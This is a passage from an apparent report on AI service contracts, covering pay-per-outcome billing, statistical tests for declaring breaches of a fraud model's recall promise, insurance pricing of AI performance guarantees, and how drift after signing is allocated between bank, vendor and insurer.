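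Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, give each success criterion a weight and treat the job as done when the weights of the criteria met reach a threshold. A job can therefore count as done even when it fails the most important criterion. If the correct refund has a weight of 0.4, a polite reply 0.3 and a quick one 0.3, with a threshold of 0.6, the assistant can succeed with a polite, quick reply and the wrong refund. The bank should require the correct refund as a separate condition.

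Ye and Tan also set limits on time and spending, citing a system whose agents looped for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. Every contract ends in one of four states: fulfilled, violated, expired or terminated. A single final state makes it easier to decide who owes what, provided the definitions don't overlap. Ye and Tan describe a violation as a breach of any resource or time limit, which would include a missed deadline, but their formal rules classify a missed deadline as "expired". If the two states led to different payments, the parties could dispute what was owed for a late job.

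### Paying per outcome

Instead of paying a penalty for failure, some sellers charge only when the agent succeeds, so the trigger determines whether the customer pays at all. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that this gives sellers better incentives than the usual pricing. Charging per *token*, the small unit of text that a model processes, can reward wordy answers, and a flat subscription can reward answers that cost the seller little to produce. They cite guidance from Amazon that suggests paying a recruiting agent one fee for each successful candidate it screens and another for each hire.

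The main difficulty is the cost of checking the work. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment with a contract under which the customer first measured an answer's length, which is free, and paid for a closer inspection only if the answer was short. The customer did 14% better under this contract than under the best one that did not adapt in this way.

Intercom, a customer-service software company, publishes the billing rules for its AI agent, Fin. According to Sher in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, a *resolution* costs $0.99 and occurs when the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. A separate pricing page on Fin's website counts 24 hours of silence as leaving.

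| What happens | Charge |
|---|---|
| The customer writes "that helped" | $0.99 |
| The customer is frustrated by the answer and leaves without saying so | $0.99 |
| Fin asks a clarifying question and the customer never replies | None |
| The customer asks for a person | Usually none |
| Fin hands the case to a person because the business set up that step | $0.99 |
| The customer returns to the same conversation for more help | Intercom deducts the earlier charge |

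Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* explains that the company moved from charging for resolutions to charging for "outcomes", which also include planned handovers of a case to a person. A customer whose contract only refers to the seller's web page could end up paying for something new, so it should copy the definition of an outcome into the contract.

Intercom's definition of a resolution is easy to verify, because timestamps and messages settle nearly every case. But it counts a customer's silence after an answer as a resolution, even if the customer has given up. Suppose Fin handled 10,000 of the bank's conversations and 6,000 ended in silence after an answer, but 600 of those customers had given up and phoned the bank. The bank would pay $5,940, including $594 for those 600 failures. The phone calls would not cancel the charges, because a call is not a return to the same conversation.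 The bank could ask for a broader rule that reverses the charge if the customer makes contact about the same payment through any channel within a week.

Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a stricter test. For agents that handle customers' messages, Zendesk typically waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has a language model check the conversation before it counts a resolution. That should catch some of the customers who gave up, but the seller's own AI judge then decides what the buyer pays. If that judge made errors at the same rates as the one in the earlier example, it would approve 180 of the 600 failures and reject 540 of the 5,400 real resolutions. The seller would bill for 5,040 conversations instead of 5,400, which would give it a reason to choose a more lenient judge. The bank could protect itself by having people read a random sample of billed and unbilled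 conversations and adjusting the bill to match what they find.

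## How much evidence should it take to declare a breach?

The bank and its vendor have agreed on a metric, but a sample can only estimate it. The model's *true recall* is the share of fraud it would catch over a very long run of cases like the bank's. Its *measured recall* is the share it caught among the cases an auditor scored. The two differ by chance, so any threshold can lead to either of two mistakes. In a *false trigger*, the auditor declares a breach although true recall meets the promise. In a *missed trigger*, true recall falls short and nobody declares a breach.

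### What 400 frauds can show

Suppose audit firm X scores 400 confirmed frauds and declares a breach if the model missed more than 20, meaning measured recall is below 95%. If the model misses each fraud with the same probability, independently of the rest, the number of misses follows the *binomial distribution*. At a true recall of 96%, the chance of exactly k misses is C(400, k) × 0.04^k × 0.96^(400 − k), where C(400, k) is the number of ways to pick k cases out of 400. The chance of declaring a breach is the sum of these chances for every k from 21 to 400.

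| True recall | Expected misses in 400 | Chance of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 12 | 1.0% |
| 96% | 16 | 12.7% |
| 95% | 20 | 44.1% |
| 94% | 24 | 76.5% |
| 92% | 32 | 98.7% |

If the vendor's own test result of 96% is right, the vendor has kept its promise but still faces a 12.7% chance of a false trigger each quarter. Over four quarters, the chance of at least one false trigger is 1 − 0.873^4, or 42%. A model with 94% recall breaks the promise, but the clause fails to trigger 23.5% of the time.

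The cost of a false trigger depends on the payout function. Under the all-or-nothing clause described earlier, a vendor with 96% recall would pay an average of $12,700 a quarter because of false triggers. Under the linear clause, the vendor pays $2,500 for each miss beyond 20 in the sample, and the average falls to about $860 because most false triggers exceed the limit by only a few misses. At 94% recall, the vendor pays an average of about $11,200 a quarter under the linear clause, close to the $10,000 that the extra missed frauds cost the bank.

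### Who bears the doubt

Of the three ways to reduce these mistakes, only a larger sample helps both parties. If X scores all 2,000 of the quarter's confirmed frauds and declares a breach above 100 misses, the false trigger rate at 96% recall drops to 1.2% and the missed trigger rate at 94% recall drops to 3.1%, but X has to check five times as many records. However large the sample, a model with exactly 95% recall would still fail almost half the time.

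The contract should also specify whether the promise covers the model's long-run recall or only its recall in that quarter. If it covers only that quarter, scoring all 2,000 frauds leaves no sampling error, and the vendor bears the risk that those frauds were unusually hard to detect.

The parties could instead leave a gap between the promise and the trigger. The vendor still promises 95% recall but pays only if measured recall is below 93%, which takes at least 29 misses in 400. This makes false triggers rare, but if true recall is 94%, the bank receives no payment 83% of the time. The bank should ask for a lower price in return.

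A rule based on a *confidence bound* calculates the gap from how often a model with exactly 95% recall would miss a given number of frauds. Out of 400 frauds, such a model would miss 27 or more 7.3% of the time and 28 or more 4.8% of the time. If the contract requires 95% confidence that the vendor broke its promise, the breach therefore starts at 28 misses. In the draft clause's example, the model caught 372 of 400 frauds, so the bank would have just enough evidence.

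The same calculation can favour the bank. If the vendor must show with 95% confidence that it kept its promise, the model may miss at most 12 of the 400. A model with 96% recall would fail that test in four out of five quarters.

| Rule | Breach starts at | False trigger at 96% recall | Missed trigger at 94% recall | Who gets the benefit of the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 frauds, no allowance | 21 misses | 12.7% | 23.5% | Neither |
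| 400, payment only below 93% | 29 | 0.2% | 82.9% | Vendor |
| 400, 95% confidence in a breach | 28 | 0.3% | 77.4% | Vendor |
| 400, 95% confidence in compliance | 13 | 81.2% | 0.4% | Bank |
| All 2,000, no allowance | 101 | 1.2% | 3.1% | Neither |
| All 2,000, 95% confidence in a breach | 117 | Under 0.01% | 38% | Vendor |

A contract that only mentions "95% confidence" doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof, which determines whether the threshold is 13 misses or 28. It also doesn't specify which formula to use. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems statistically, uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is general and simple but very cautious. The paper warns that models that are safe enough might fail the test, forcing developers to retrain or abandon them.

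In the bank's case, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 6.1 points for 400 frauds. A bank that had to prove a breach would need 45 misses instead of 28. A vendor that had to prove compliance could not pass with 400 frauds even if the model caught all of them. The simplest solution is to list the number of misses that counts as a breach for each sample size, so that nobody has to choose a formula later.

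With a linear payout and all 2,000 frauds scored, the parties could reasonably do without any allowance. Wrongly declaring a breach and missing a real one would both be rare and cost little, and the parties wouldn't have to argue about the burden of proof. An all-or-nothing payment of $100,000 gives them more reason to require confidence before declaring a breach.

### Errors too rare to appear in a sample

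Some promises concern errors so rare that a sample may contain none. If errors are independent and occur with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n outputs is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) for small p. To rule out a rate of p with 95% confidence, an auditor needs that chance to be at most 5%, so pn must be at least ln 20, or about 3. An auditor who finds no errors in n outputs can then say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

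To support a claim of less than one error in 100,000, such as the one Pieces advertised for its hospital summaries, an auditor would have to review about 300,000 outputs and find no errors. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. If the auditor found one error, they would have to review about 474,000 outputs in total. A system with half the claimed error rate, one in 200,000, would produce 300,000 outputs without an error only 22% of the time.

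*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) applies the rule to ordinary software, where showing that a program fails less than once in a billion runs takes about three billion runs without a failure. The paper reduces the testing needed by proving mathematically that the program works for most inputs and sampling only the rest. That approach needs an exact definition of a correct result, and there isn't one for a summary of a patient's records. A seller of generated text would usually do better to promise a failure rate that is practical to check.

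For more common errors, a small sample with no failures can be enough. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software agents in simulated environments, calculates that about 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate under 5% with 90% confidence, and that the number of runs needed rises rapidly as the observed failure rate approaches that limit. At 95% confidence, the bank's vendor could prove compliance with 59 frauds and no misses, but a model with 96% recall would catch all 59 only 9% of the time. If the model missed 4% of the frauds in the sample, the vendor would need a sample of about 1,350 frauds.

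To save money, *CORE-RL* suggests adding test runs only while a pass still looks possible. This is safe if the vendor gets one verdict at the end. If the vendor can claim a pass after any batch of runs, each batch gives it another chance to pass by luck, and the stated confidence is too high.

### Checking every week

The bank would have the same advantage if it checked for a breach every week. It has about 154 frauds a week, and missing 8 of them would put that week's recall below 95%. A model with 96% recall would miss 8 or more in 28% of weeks, so over the 13 weeks of a quarter, its chance of failing at least one check would be more than 98%.

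Requiring 95% confidence each week isn't enough to solve the problem. If a model has exactly 95% recall, thirteen separate weekly checks, each with a 5% chance of a false trigger, give a 49% chance of at least one false trigger. If the bank instead judges the running total for the quarter each week, the checks overlap and the chance falls to between 15% and 20%, but it still grows with every further check.

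Engineers who monitor models in use have long had this problem. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposed alarms that can run continuously without increasing false alarms and that ignore data changes that don't hurt performance. The bank and its vendor can write the same kind of test into their clause.

### A test that stays valid at any time

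Velasevic and colleagues describe a test that works like a bet against the vendor's promise. The auditor starts with a score, E, of 1 and updates it after each confirmed fraud:

new E = old E × (1 + λ(s0 − s))

Here s0 is the promised recall of 0.95, s is 1 if the model caught the fraud and 0 if it missed it, and λ is the stake. E rises after a miss and falls after a catch. The stake cannot exceed 1/(1 − s0), which is 20 here, because a larger one could make E negative. At a stake of 20, a single catch would reduce E to zero permanently, so a useful stake is much smaller.

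With λ at about 1.053, each miss doubles E and each catch multiplies it by about 0.947. Four misses in 40 cases would raise E to about 2.3, while four misses in 100 cases would leave it at about 0.09. If true recall is exactly 95%, the average multiplier is 0.95 × 0.947 + 0.05 × 2 = 1, so E stays the same on average. If true recall is higher, E shrinks on average.

The auditor declares a breach when E reaches 1/α, where α is the false trigger rate the parties accept. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If true recall is at least 95% throughout, the probability that E ever reaches 1/α is at most α. This follows from *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the example of a gambler making a series of fair bets, whose chance of ever doubling his money is at most one half. Similarly, his chance of ever multiplying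 it by 20 is at most one in 20. The bank can therefore check every week, or after every fraud, without raising the false trigger rate above 5%.

The test quickly detects a model that is clearly failing. At 90% true recall, the logarithm of E grows by an average of 0.1 × ln 2 + 0.9 × ln 0.947, or about 0.0207, per case. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so E reaches 20 after roughly 145 fraud cases, or about a week's worth at the bank. Some runs would end within 50 cases, while others would take more than 300.

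The stake λ determines which failures the test can detect. According to Velasevic and colleagues, the best stake for telling a promised recall p from a lower recall q is (1 − q/p)/(1 − p). With p at 95% and q at 90%, that gives 1.053. At that stake, E tends to shrink whenever true recall is above about 92.8%, so the test would usually miss a model with 94% recall, however long it ran. A stake of 0.21 is best for detecting 94% recall, but it needs about 3,000 cases on average, or one and a half quarters of data. The contract must fix λ, or a rule for choosing it, because the guarantee holds only if the auditor sets each stake before seeing the result.

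The parties also have to decide when to reset E to 1. Suppose the model has 96% recall for a quarter and then drops to 90%. E would be about 10^−21 at the end of the good quarter. Without a reset, it would take nearly 2,500 more frauds to reach 20, leaving the bank unprotected for more than a quarter. Resetting E each quarter avoids this, but each quarter then has its own 5% risk of a false trigger, which adds up to as much as 18.5% over a year.

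Late labels can also bias the test. Reports of missed fraud arrive slowly, so early results would push E down. The auditor should process cases in order of transaction date, each after its 90 days have passed. The bank would then learn of a failure about three months late, however often it checked.

A test that allows checking at any time is less likely to detect a breach than a single test on the full quarter's data. Suppose true recall is 94%. A single test at 95% confidence on the quarter's 2,000 frauds would detect the breach 62% of the time. The betting test with the best stake would detect it within the quarter a little over 40% of the time. *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* (2026) reports that tests of this type often lose substantial power when the maximum sample size is known in advance.

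*The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) explains how to recover some of the sensitivity a betting test loses when its threshold is 1/α. That threshold can be stricter than necessary, so a test designed to raise false alarms 5% of the time might do so only 3.2% of the time. The parties can calculate a lower threshold if they fix the last case in advance and nobody continues the test beyond it. A quarterly clause has a natural end, so the bank could use this method. The simplest arrangement is probably to run a weekly betting test as an early warning and decide the payment with a single count at the end of the quarter.

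### When frauds come in batches

All these calculations assume that misses are independent, but criminals reuse methods that work. Suppose the 400 frauds in the sample consist of 40 batches of ten similar payments, and the model catches or misses each batch as a whole. The sample then contains only 40 independent cases.

| Rule for 400 frauds | Independent frauds | Batches of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Breach above 20 misses: false trigger at 96% recall | 12.7% | 21.4% |
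| Breach above 20 misses: missed trigger at 94% recall | 23.5% | 56.7% |
| 95% confidence in a breach: breach at exactly 95% recall | 4.8% | 32.3% |

Both parties can be less sure of the outcome, and the confidence rule no longer keeps the false trigger rate at 5%. The betting test does even worse, because a missed batch multiplies E by 1,024, while a caught batch only cuts it to about 58% of its value. If the model missed any of the first eight batches, E would reach 20. With a true recall of 95%, E would reach 20 at some point in the 40 batches 48% of the time, although the parties had accepted a false trigger rate of 5%.

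Ville's inequality does not apply here because its condition no longer holds. Velasevic and colleagues require that the expected score on the next case meet the promise whatever has happened before. After the first miss in a batch, the chance of catching the next payment is close to zero, so an average recall of 95% over the quarter does not satisfy this requirement.

The parties can solve most of this problem by treating each batch as one case and setting s to the share of the batch's payments that the model caught. If the model misses a whole batch, E then only doubles. The contract would need to define a batch, for example as frauds at the same merchant within 24 hours, and the definition will sometimes be wrong. The bank should also accept that a quarter with 400 frauds in 40 batches provides less evidence than one with 400 independent frauds.

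### How insurers estimate the risk

An insurer that backs the vendor's promise has to estimate how likely a breach is before it has seen any claims. Munich Re's Michael Berger, quoted in Urosevic's *Insurers brace for 'silent AI' exposures as underwriting methods evolve*, argues that test results can substitute for claims data. If the developer tested the model in a statistically sound way, the insurer can infer the distribution of its errors and set a price.

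Munich Re researchers and university colleagues have published methods for this step. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna, Berger and colleagues, 2023) studies models that predict a number, such as a house price. It uses *conformal prediction*, which puts a range around each prediction that is guaranteed to contain the true answer a stated share of the time. The method uses the model's errors on past labelled cases and doesn't assume that they follow a bell curve or any other shape.

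Singh and colleagues reverse the method by starting with the error a customer can tolerate. They find the widest guaranteed range that fits within it and use that range's failure rate as the estimate. They prove that the estimate is, on average, no lower than the true failure rate. It matters to an insurer that the estimate for any one model can still be too low.

The researchers also simulated inputs that moved away from the original data. As the change grew, the standard method began to understate the risk. When the method gave more weight to past cases resembling the new ones, its estimates stayed conservative but varied more. The researchers assumed they knew the correct weights, which an insurer would have to estimate.

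A fraud model sorts cases into classes, so *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) is a closer match. These models report a probability with each answer, but the probabilities are often too high, and an insurer that trusted them would undercharge. Ghandwani and colleagues adapted the reversed method to classifiers and tested it on five image datasets. Its estimates were reasonable and usually cautious, but the researchers could not prove that this would always be the case.

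Their method estimates the chance of any wrong answer. For the bank's model that chance is about 0.8%, and nearly all of those errors are false alarms. To insure a promise about recall, the insurer would have to apply the method to confirmed frauds alone, which would leave it 2,000 cases a quarter instead of a million.

### From a distribution to a threshold and a premium

Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications* reports that Munich Re first reviews how the developer built and tested the model, then bases the guarantee threshold on the probability distribution of the chosen metric. Prosiegel's presentation to actuaries, *Insuring AI* (2023), describes the product as insurance against errors above the expected level and lists the data Munich Re reviews, including stress tests and how performance varies over time and between subsets of cases. In *Munich Re sees strong growth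 in AI insurance*, Berger told Computer Weekly that the approach comes from reinsurance, where Munich Re already models how far an insurer's losses differ from the level it priced for.

Variation over time can matter more than sampling error. Suppose the vendor's quarterly recall has averaged 96%. With 2,000 frauds a quarter, chance alone would give it a standard deviation of 0.44 points. If the vendor's records show a standard deviation of one point, the extra variation must come from something else, such as changes in fraud. If quarterly results follow a bell curve, the insurer could compare thresholds as follows:

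| Threshold | Chance of a claim in a quarter | Expected yearly payout, all-or-nothing | Expected yearly payout, linear from the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15.9% | $63,500 | $3,300 |
| 94% | 2.3% | $9,100 | $340 |
| 93% | 0.1% | $540 | $15 |

If only chance variation mattered, the probability of a claim at the 95% threshold would be 1.2% per quarter, so an insurer that ignored the vendor's history would badly underprice the policy. The insurer might offer cover only below 94%, and the vendor would then have to bear losses from the first point itself or promise the bank a lower threshold. The bell curve is also a simplification. Urosevic reports that Berger told a Canadian insurance conference that standard actuarial assumptions, such as the law of large numbers, do not hold for AI errors. A few very bad quarters could cost far more than the figures in the table.

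The premium has to cover more than the expected payout. In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021) add a loading to the expected payout and a charge for the capital the insurer must hold against unusually bad years. For the all-or-nothing clause with a 94% threshold, a 25% loading on the expected $9,100 gives about $11,400. In the worst 5% of years, the insurer would pay an average of $106,000, about $97,000 above expectation. If capital costs 10% a year, holding that $97,000 adds $9,700, for a premium of about $21,000.

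Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also suggest that the insurer fix the score at which the model raises an alarm. In their case study of breast cancer screening and diagnosis, choosing that score to maximise accuracy led to up to four times the extreme-loss risk of choosing it to limit such losses. The bank's contract already fixes the alarm score, so the insurer could make it a condition of cover.

### When many insured models fail together

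An insurer normally lowers its capital cost by holding many policies. If it covered 20 vendors on these terms and their models failed independently, the worst 5% of years would cost an average of about $25,000 per policy instead of $106,000, and the premium would fall from $21,000 to about $13,000. If all 20 models always failed together, pooling would not lower the premium.

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), another study involving Munich Re, Li, Sarna and Lin trained different kinds of model on the same data and compared which cases each got wrong. Models with similar designs tended to make the same errors, and the correlations were more widespread among language models than among image classifiers. The researchers used small data sets and did not try to make the models accurate, so the size of the effect may differ for commercial products.

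*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found something similar in finished products. On 568 forecasting questions, the errors of three older models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77. The study gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Fraud vendors that build on different foundation models may therefore still fail on the same new scam.

Insurers mostly agree on the direction of this risk, but they have almost no claims history to measure it with. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes it as low or manageable through exclusions for now, because most AI systems have narrow uses and the market is young. It predicts that the risk will grow quickly as more companies depend on a few model providers. The bank should check whether the vendor's policy excludes failures that hit many customers at once, because that exclusion would remove cover in the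 quarter when a new type of fraud spreads.

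## What happens when the data or the model changes after signing?

A fraud model can start to fail when a new scam spreads, even if nobody has changed the model. This is *distribution shift*, a change after testing in the inputs a system receives or in how those inputs relate to the correct answers. The vendor may also update the model. Either change can push measured recall below 95%, so the contract has to specify which changes the vendor pays for.

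### Three kinds of shift

The fraud model's inputs are facts about a payment, such as the amount, the merchant and the customer's device. Researchers distinguish three kinds of shift.

| Shift | What changes | Example at the bank | Visible without labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of payments; a payment with given features is as likely to be fraud as before | The bank signs up thousands of students, who shop online late at night | Yes |
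| Label shift | The share of payments that are fraud; fraud and genuine payments look the same as before | Fraud attempts halve after police arrest a gang | Partly |
| Concept drift | The chance that a payment with given features is fraud | Criminals start testing stolen cards on small grocery purchases, which used to be safe | No |

The last column follows *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, in which Oleg Solozobov added artificial shifts to about 590,000 transactions. Monitoring without labels detected every covariate shift but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. Criminals have good reason to cause that kind of drift because they want their payments to look normal.

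The bank can partly detect label shift because the number of alarms changes with the amount of fraud. At signing, the model flagged 96% of fraud and about 0.81% of genuine payments. If it raises 9,048 alarms in a later quarter, and fraudulent and genuine payments each look as they did before, the bank must have had about 1,000 frauds. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) calls this calculation the confusion matrix approach and lists it as one of the two main ways to estimate a label shift.

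### A fall from 96% to 93% with the same model

Suppose the bank sees two types of fraud. In stolen-number fraud, a criminal enters someone else's card details, and the model catches 99% of cases. In an account takeover, a criminal gets into the cardholder's own account, so the payments look more like the customer's, and the model catches 84%. Then the number of takeovers doubles.

| | Frauds at signing | Missed | Frauds later | Missed |
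|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen numbers | 1,600 | 16 | 1,200 | 12 |
| Account takeovers | 400 | 64 | 800 | 128 |
| Total | 2,000 | 80 | 2,000 | 140 |
| Recall | 96% | | 93% | |

The model still catches each type at the same rate as it did at signing, but the vendor owes $20,000 for the quarter under the linear clause.

The contract should not rely on the researchers' terms to allocate this loss, because more than one of them fits. If the two types of fraud are separate labels, the change is label shift, since only their shares have changed. If the only labels are fraud and genuine, the change is also concept drift, because a payment from a familiar account is now more likely to be fraud. If a clause excluded "concept drift", the parties' experts would have to argue about which description applied.

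### A frozen test set or live payments

The parties could measure recall on a frozen test set, a file of labelled payments that they store at signing and never change. An outside expert can rerun the model on it at any time and check the result. But this test can only detect changes in the model. An unchanged model would score 96% every quarter, even if it were missing half of the bank's current fraud.

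Live payments show the model's current performance, but the bank's own actions affect the result. Suppose the bank adds a simple rule that blocks half of the stolen-number fraud before it reaches the model. In a quarter with the original mix of fraud, the model would then receive 800 stolen-number frauds and 400 takeovers, and miss 72 of the 1,200. Its recall would be 94%, so the vendor would owe $10,000 even though the bank would lose less money than before.

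Customers also change their data without telling the vendor. *Something Went Bump in the Data*, by the fraud-detection company SentiLink, describes a client that changed its application form. Most applicants had previously left out their email address, but after the change nearly all of them supplied it. SentiLink's monitoring raised an alarm, but the model was still catching as much fraud as before, so the company reset its baseline. A trigger based on changes in the inputs would have fired unnecessarily.

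Late labels can also bias the live figure. Prati and de Faria explain that if a label's arrival is unrelated to both the model's decision and the label itself, the figure is merely out of date. Otherwise it is biased. The arrival of the bank's labels depends on both, as described earlier, so its live figure is biased.

### Reweighting to an agreed mix

A third reference lies between these two. The parties agree on a standard mix at signing, here 80% stolen-number fraud and 20% takeovers. Each quarter, they measure live recall for each type and combine the results in those proportions. In the quarter when takeovers doubled, this gives 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 84% = 96%. The vendor owes nothing, and the bank bears the $20,000.

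| What happens | Frozen test set | Live | Live, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers double | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| The bank's new rule blocks half of the stolen-number fraud first | 96% | 94% | 96% |
| Criminals improve, and the model catches 74% of takeovers | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| The vendor's update lowers takeover recall to 74% | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Takeovers double, and the model catches 74% of them | 96% | 89% | 94% |

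Reweighting removes the effect of a change in the mix of case types, but if the model gets worse at catching a particular type, that still counts against the vendor.

In the last row, reweighting seems to charge the vendor too little. Recall has fallen by seven points, but the reweighted figure has fallen by only two, because takeovers still have a weight of 20% when they now make up 40% of fraud. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a change in performance differently. It first applies the old error rates to the new mix, then measures how much worse the error rates have become on that mix. For the bank's two types of fraud, this method attributes three points to the mix and four to the model's weaker results on takeovers. Adding the three points back to the live figure would give 92%, and the vendor would owe $30,000 instead of $10,000. Both methods are defensible,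 so the contract should specify one.

Reweighting can also fail, for example when the change comes from a fault in the data. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) studied a model that predicts which customers will cancel a music streaming subscription. They estimated the model's F-score by reweighting older, labelled results to match the current customers. The estimate was off by 0.01 on average when customers had really become less active, but by 0.16 when a simulated database fault had recorded half of the customers as inactive. In the second case, assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of only 0.09.

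The bank could have a similar fault. If its software stopped sending delivery addresses, the model might miss more fraud of both types, which would lower the reweighted figure and count against the vendor. Leest and colleagues suggest reproducing the fault on labelled data. The parties could delete the addresses from the frozen test set and rerun the model. If recall fell from 96% to 94%, the bank would be responsible for those two points. This works only if the bank keeps a record of such faults. The test set should also have the current mix of fraud, because a fault that does little harm with one mix can do a lot with another.

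Missing labels cause a different error. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) used intensive-care records in which a patient's outcome was known only if a doctor had ordered the relevant lab test. Methods that corrected only for differences between hospitals, or only for the missing results, could misestimate how well a model would perform. Suppose the bank's customers report every missed stolen-number fraud but only half of the missed takeovers. The bank would count 64 missed takeovers instead of 128 and calculate a reweighted recall of 97.5%, when the correct figure is 96%.

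Small groups make the result erratic. If only 20 takeovers occurred in a quarter, each one the model missed would lower the reweighted figure by a point and cost the vendor up to $10,000. The bank could carry small groups forward, as it does for the floors on each type of fraud.

The parties also need a rule for new types of fraud, which have no agreed weight. If they leave a new type out, the bank has no protection against the change it probably fears most. They could set its weight to its live share and reduce the other weights in proportion. They should also revise the mix every year, or it will become outdated, as the maize variety in Malawi's drought model did.

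### Who should bear the cost of drift

The bank should bear the effects of its own decisions and errors, such as the blocking rule or a software fault. It is harder to decide who pays when criminals change their methods. The vendor can retrain the model and may see the same fraud at several customers. The bank can add its own rules but usually cannot change the model. An insurer can do neither, but it can spread the cost of a bad quarter over many policies.

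Excluding drift would remove most of the reason for buying insurance, because changes after signing account for nearly all of the expected loss. If the model and the fraud stayed as they were at signing, only chance could push recall below 95%. With 2,000 frauds a quarter, the expected payout under the linear clause would then be about $90 a year, compared with $3,300 when the extra variation in the vendor's records described earlier is included.

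Insurers and lawyers often describe the risk in these terms. In his slides for actuaries, Prosiegel of Munich Re presents covariate shift and concept drift as the performance risk of AI. The American Bar Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance* names model bias and underperformance caused by data drift as two critical risks that worry businesses. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), a survey of insurance products, found that several explicitly cover model drift. It classes such losses as insurable partly because they are often independent from one deployment to the next. Independence is doubtful for fraud models, which can fail together, as described earlier. Armilla's 2024 sample terms, by contrast, left much of the drift risk with the buyer.

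The main argument against covering drift is moral hazard. Suppose retraining would cost the vendor $30,000 and raise recall from 93% back to 96%. An uninsured vendor that owes $20,000 a quarter would retrain, because the work would pay for itself within two quarters. A fully insured vendor would owe nothing either way, so it would save $30,000 by not retraining. The bank would receive its payments but still have a model that misses too much fraud.

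This is a good reason to limit the cover, but not to exclude drift altogether. The insurer could pay half of what the vendor owes, so that the vendor still loses $10,000 a quarter and would recover the cost of retraining in three quarters. It could also limit how long it pays. The vendor has to wait about 90 days for labels and might need another couple of months to repair the model, as one of Munich Re's clients did. The policy could therefore pay in full for the quarter in which a shift appears and the next one, then stop if the vendor hasn't retrained.

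### Drift between renewals

Some drift is gradual, and an insurer can plan for it. In *Algorithmic Insurance*, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that a model's ability to tell two classes apart declines exponentially:

k(t) = k0 × e^(−δt)

Here k0 is the model's ability at signing, t is the time since then and δ is the drift rate. The insurer sets the premium at signing, so it doesn't rise as the model gets worse and the risk of extreme losses grows. Renewing the contract restores the model to k0, but the retraining and paperwork cost money, so renewing too often is wasteful and renewing too rarely lets the extra risk build up.

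The best renewal interval minimises the average monthly cost. If a renewal costs C and the monthly cost of the extra risk grows by a constant amount s each month between renewals, the best interval is √(2C/s) months. For example, if a renewal costs $18,000 and s is $1,000, the best interval is six months, at an average cost of $6,000 a month. Renewing every three or twelve months would cost $7,500 a month. If drift were four times as fast, raising s to $4,000, the best interval would be three months.

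Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki applied the general version of this model to their breast cancer case study. They assumed that a renewal costs 5% of the initial tail risk, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases.

| Best time to renew | Screening | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Slow drift (δ = 0.10 a year) | 25.4 months | 32.0 months |
| Fast drift (δ = 0.60 a year) | 11.5 months | 25.4 months |
| Slow drift, with the alarm score readjusted | Almost the same | 46.5 months |
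| Fast drift, with the alarm score readjusted | Almost the same | Renewal never pays |

Changing the score at which the model raises an alarm slows the growth of the risk, but only retraining returns the risk to its starting level. The bank's vendor has little room to change that score, because the contract fixes it and caps alarms at 12,000 a quarter, and the model already raises 10,000.

The paper recommends short contracts for uses that drift quickly, such as fraud detection, and longer ones for stable uses, such as industrial inspection. It also suggests *performance-based renewal triggers*, which reopen the contract when the model's quality falls below an agreed level. The bank's contract could require a renewal if recall stayed below 94% for two quarters in a row.

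This trigger probably suits the bank better than a fixed date. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that performance declines smoothly and the environment doesn't change suddenly during a contract, but criminals can change their methods within a week. The drift rates in the case study are also assumptions, so the renewal times illustrate the method but are not a guide for other products.

### Estimating recall before the labels arrive

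A renewal trigger based on confirmed fraud would still react at least 90 days late. Researchers have therefore tried to estimate performance without labels, most often from the model's own probabilities, as Prati and de Faria did. Suppose its fraud probabilities add up to 1,920 for the 10,000 flagged payments and 80 for the other 990,000. Estimated recall is then 1,920 out of 2,000, or 96%.

The method fails when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose criminals find a new kind of fraud that the model scores as almost certainly genuine, and they commit it 200 times. True recall drops to 1,920 out of 2,200, or 87%. The estimate stays at about 96% because the new frauds add almost nothing to the estimated number of frauds.

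Recent tests have found the same bias. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports that one common family of confidence-based methods tends to overestimate performance when the data shift. *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts* (Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on chest X-rays. The best ones gave reliable estimates when a model trained on one collection of X-rays was used on images from another. When the researchers changed the types of image to make the task harder, the model's performance fell more than the estimates did. All the methods had difficulty when the share of patients with the disease changed, although some simpler ones still estimated recall well.

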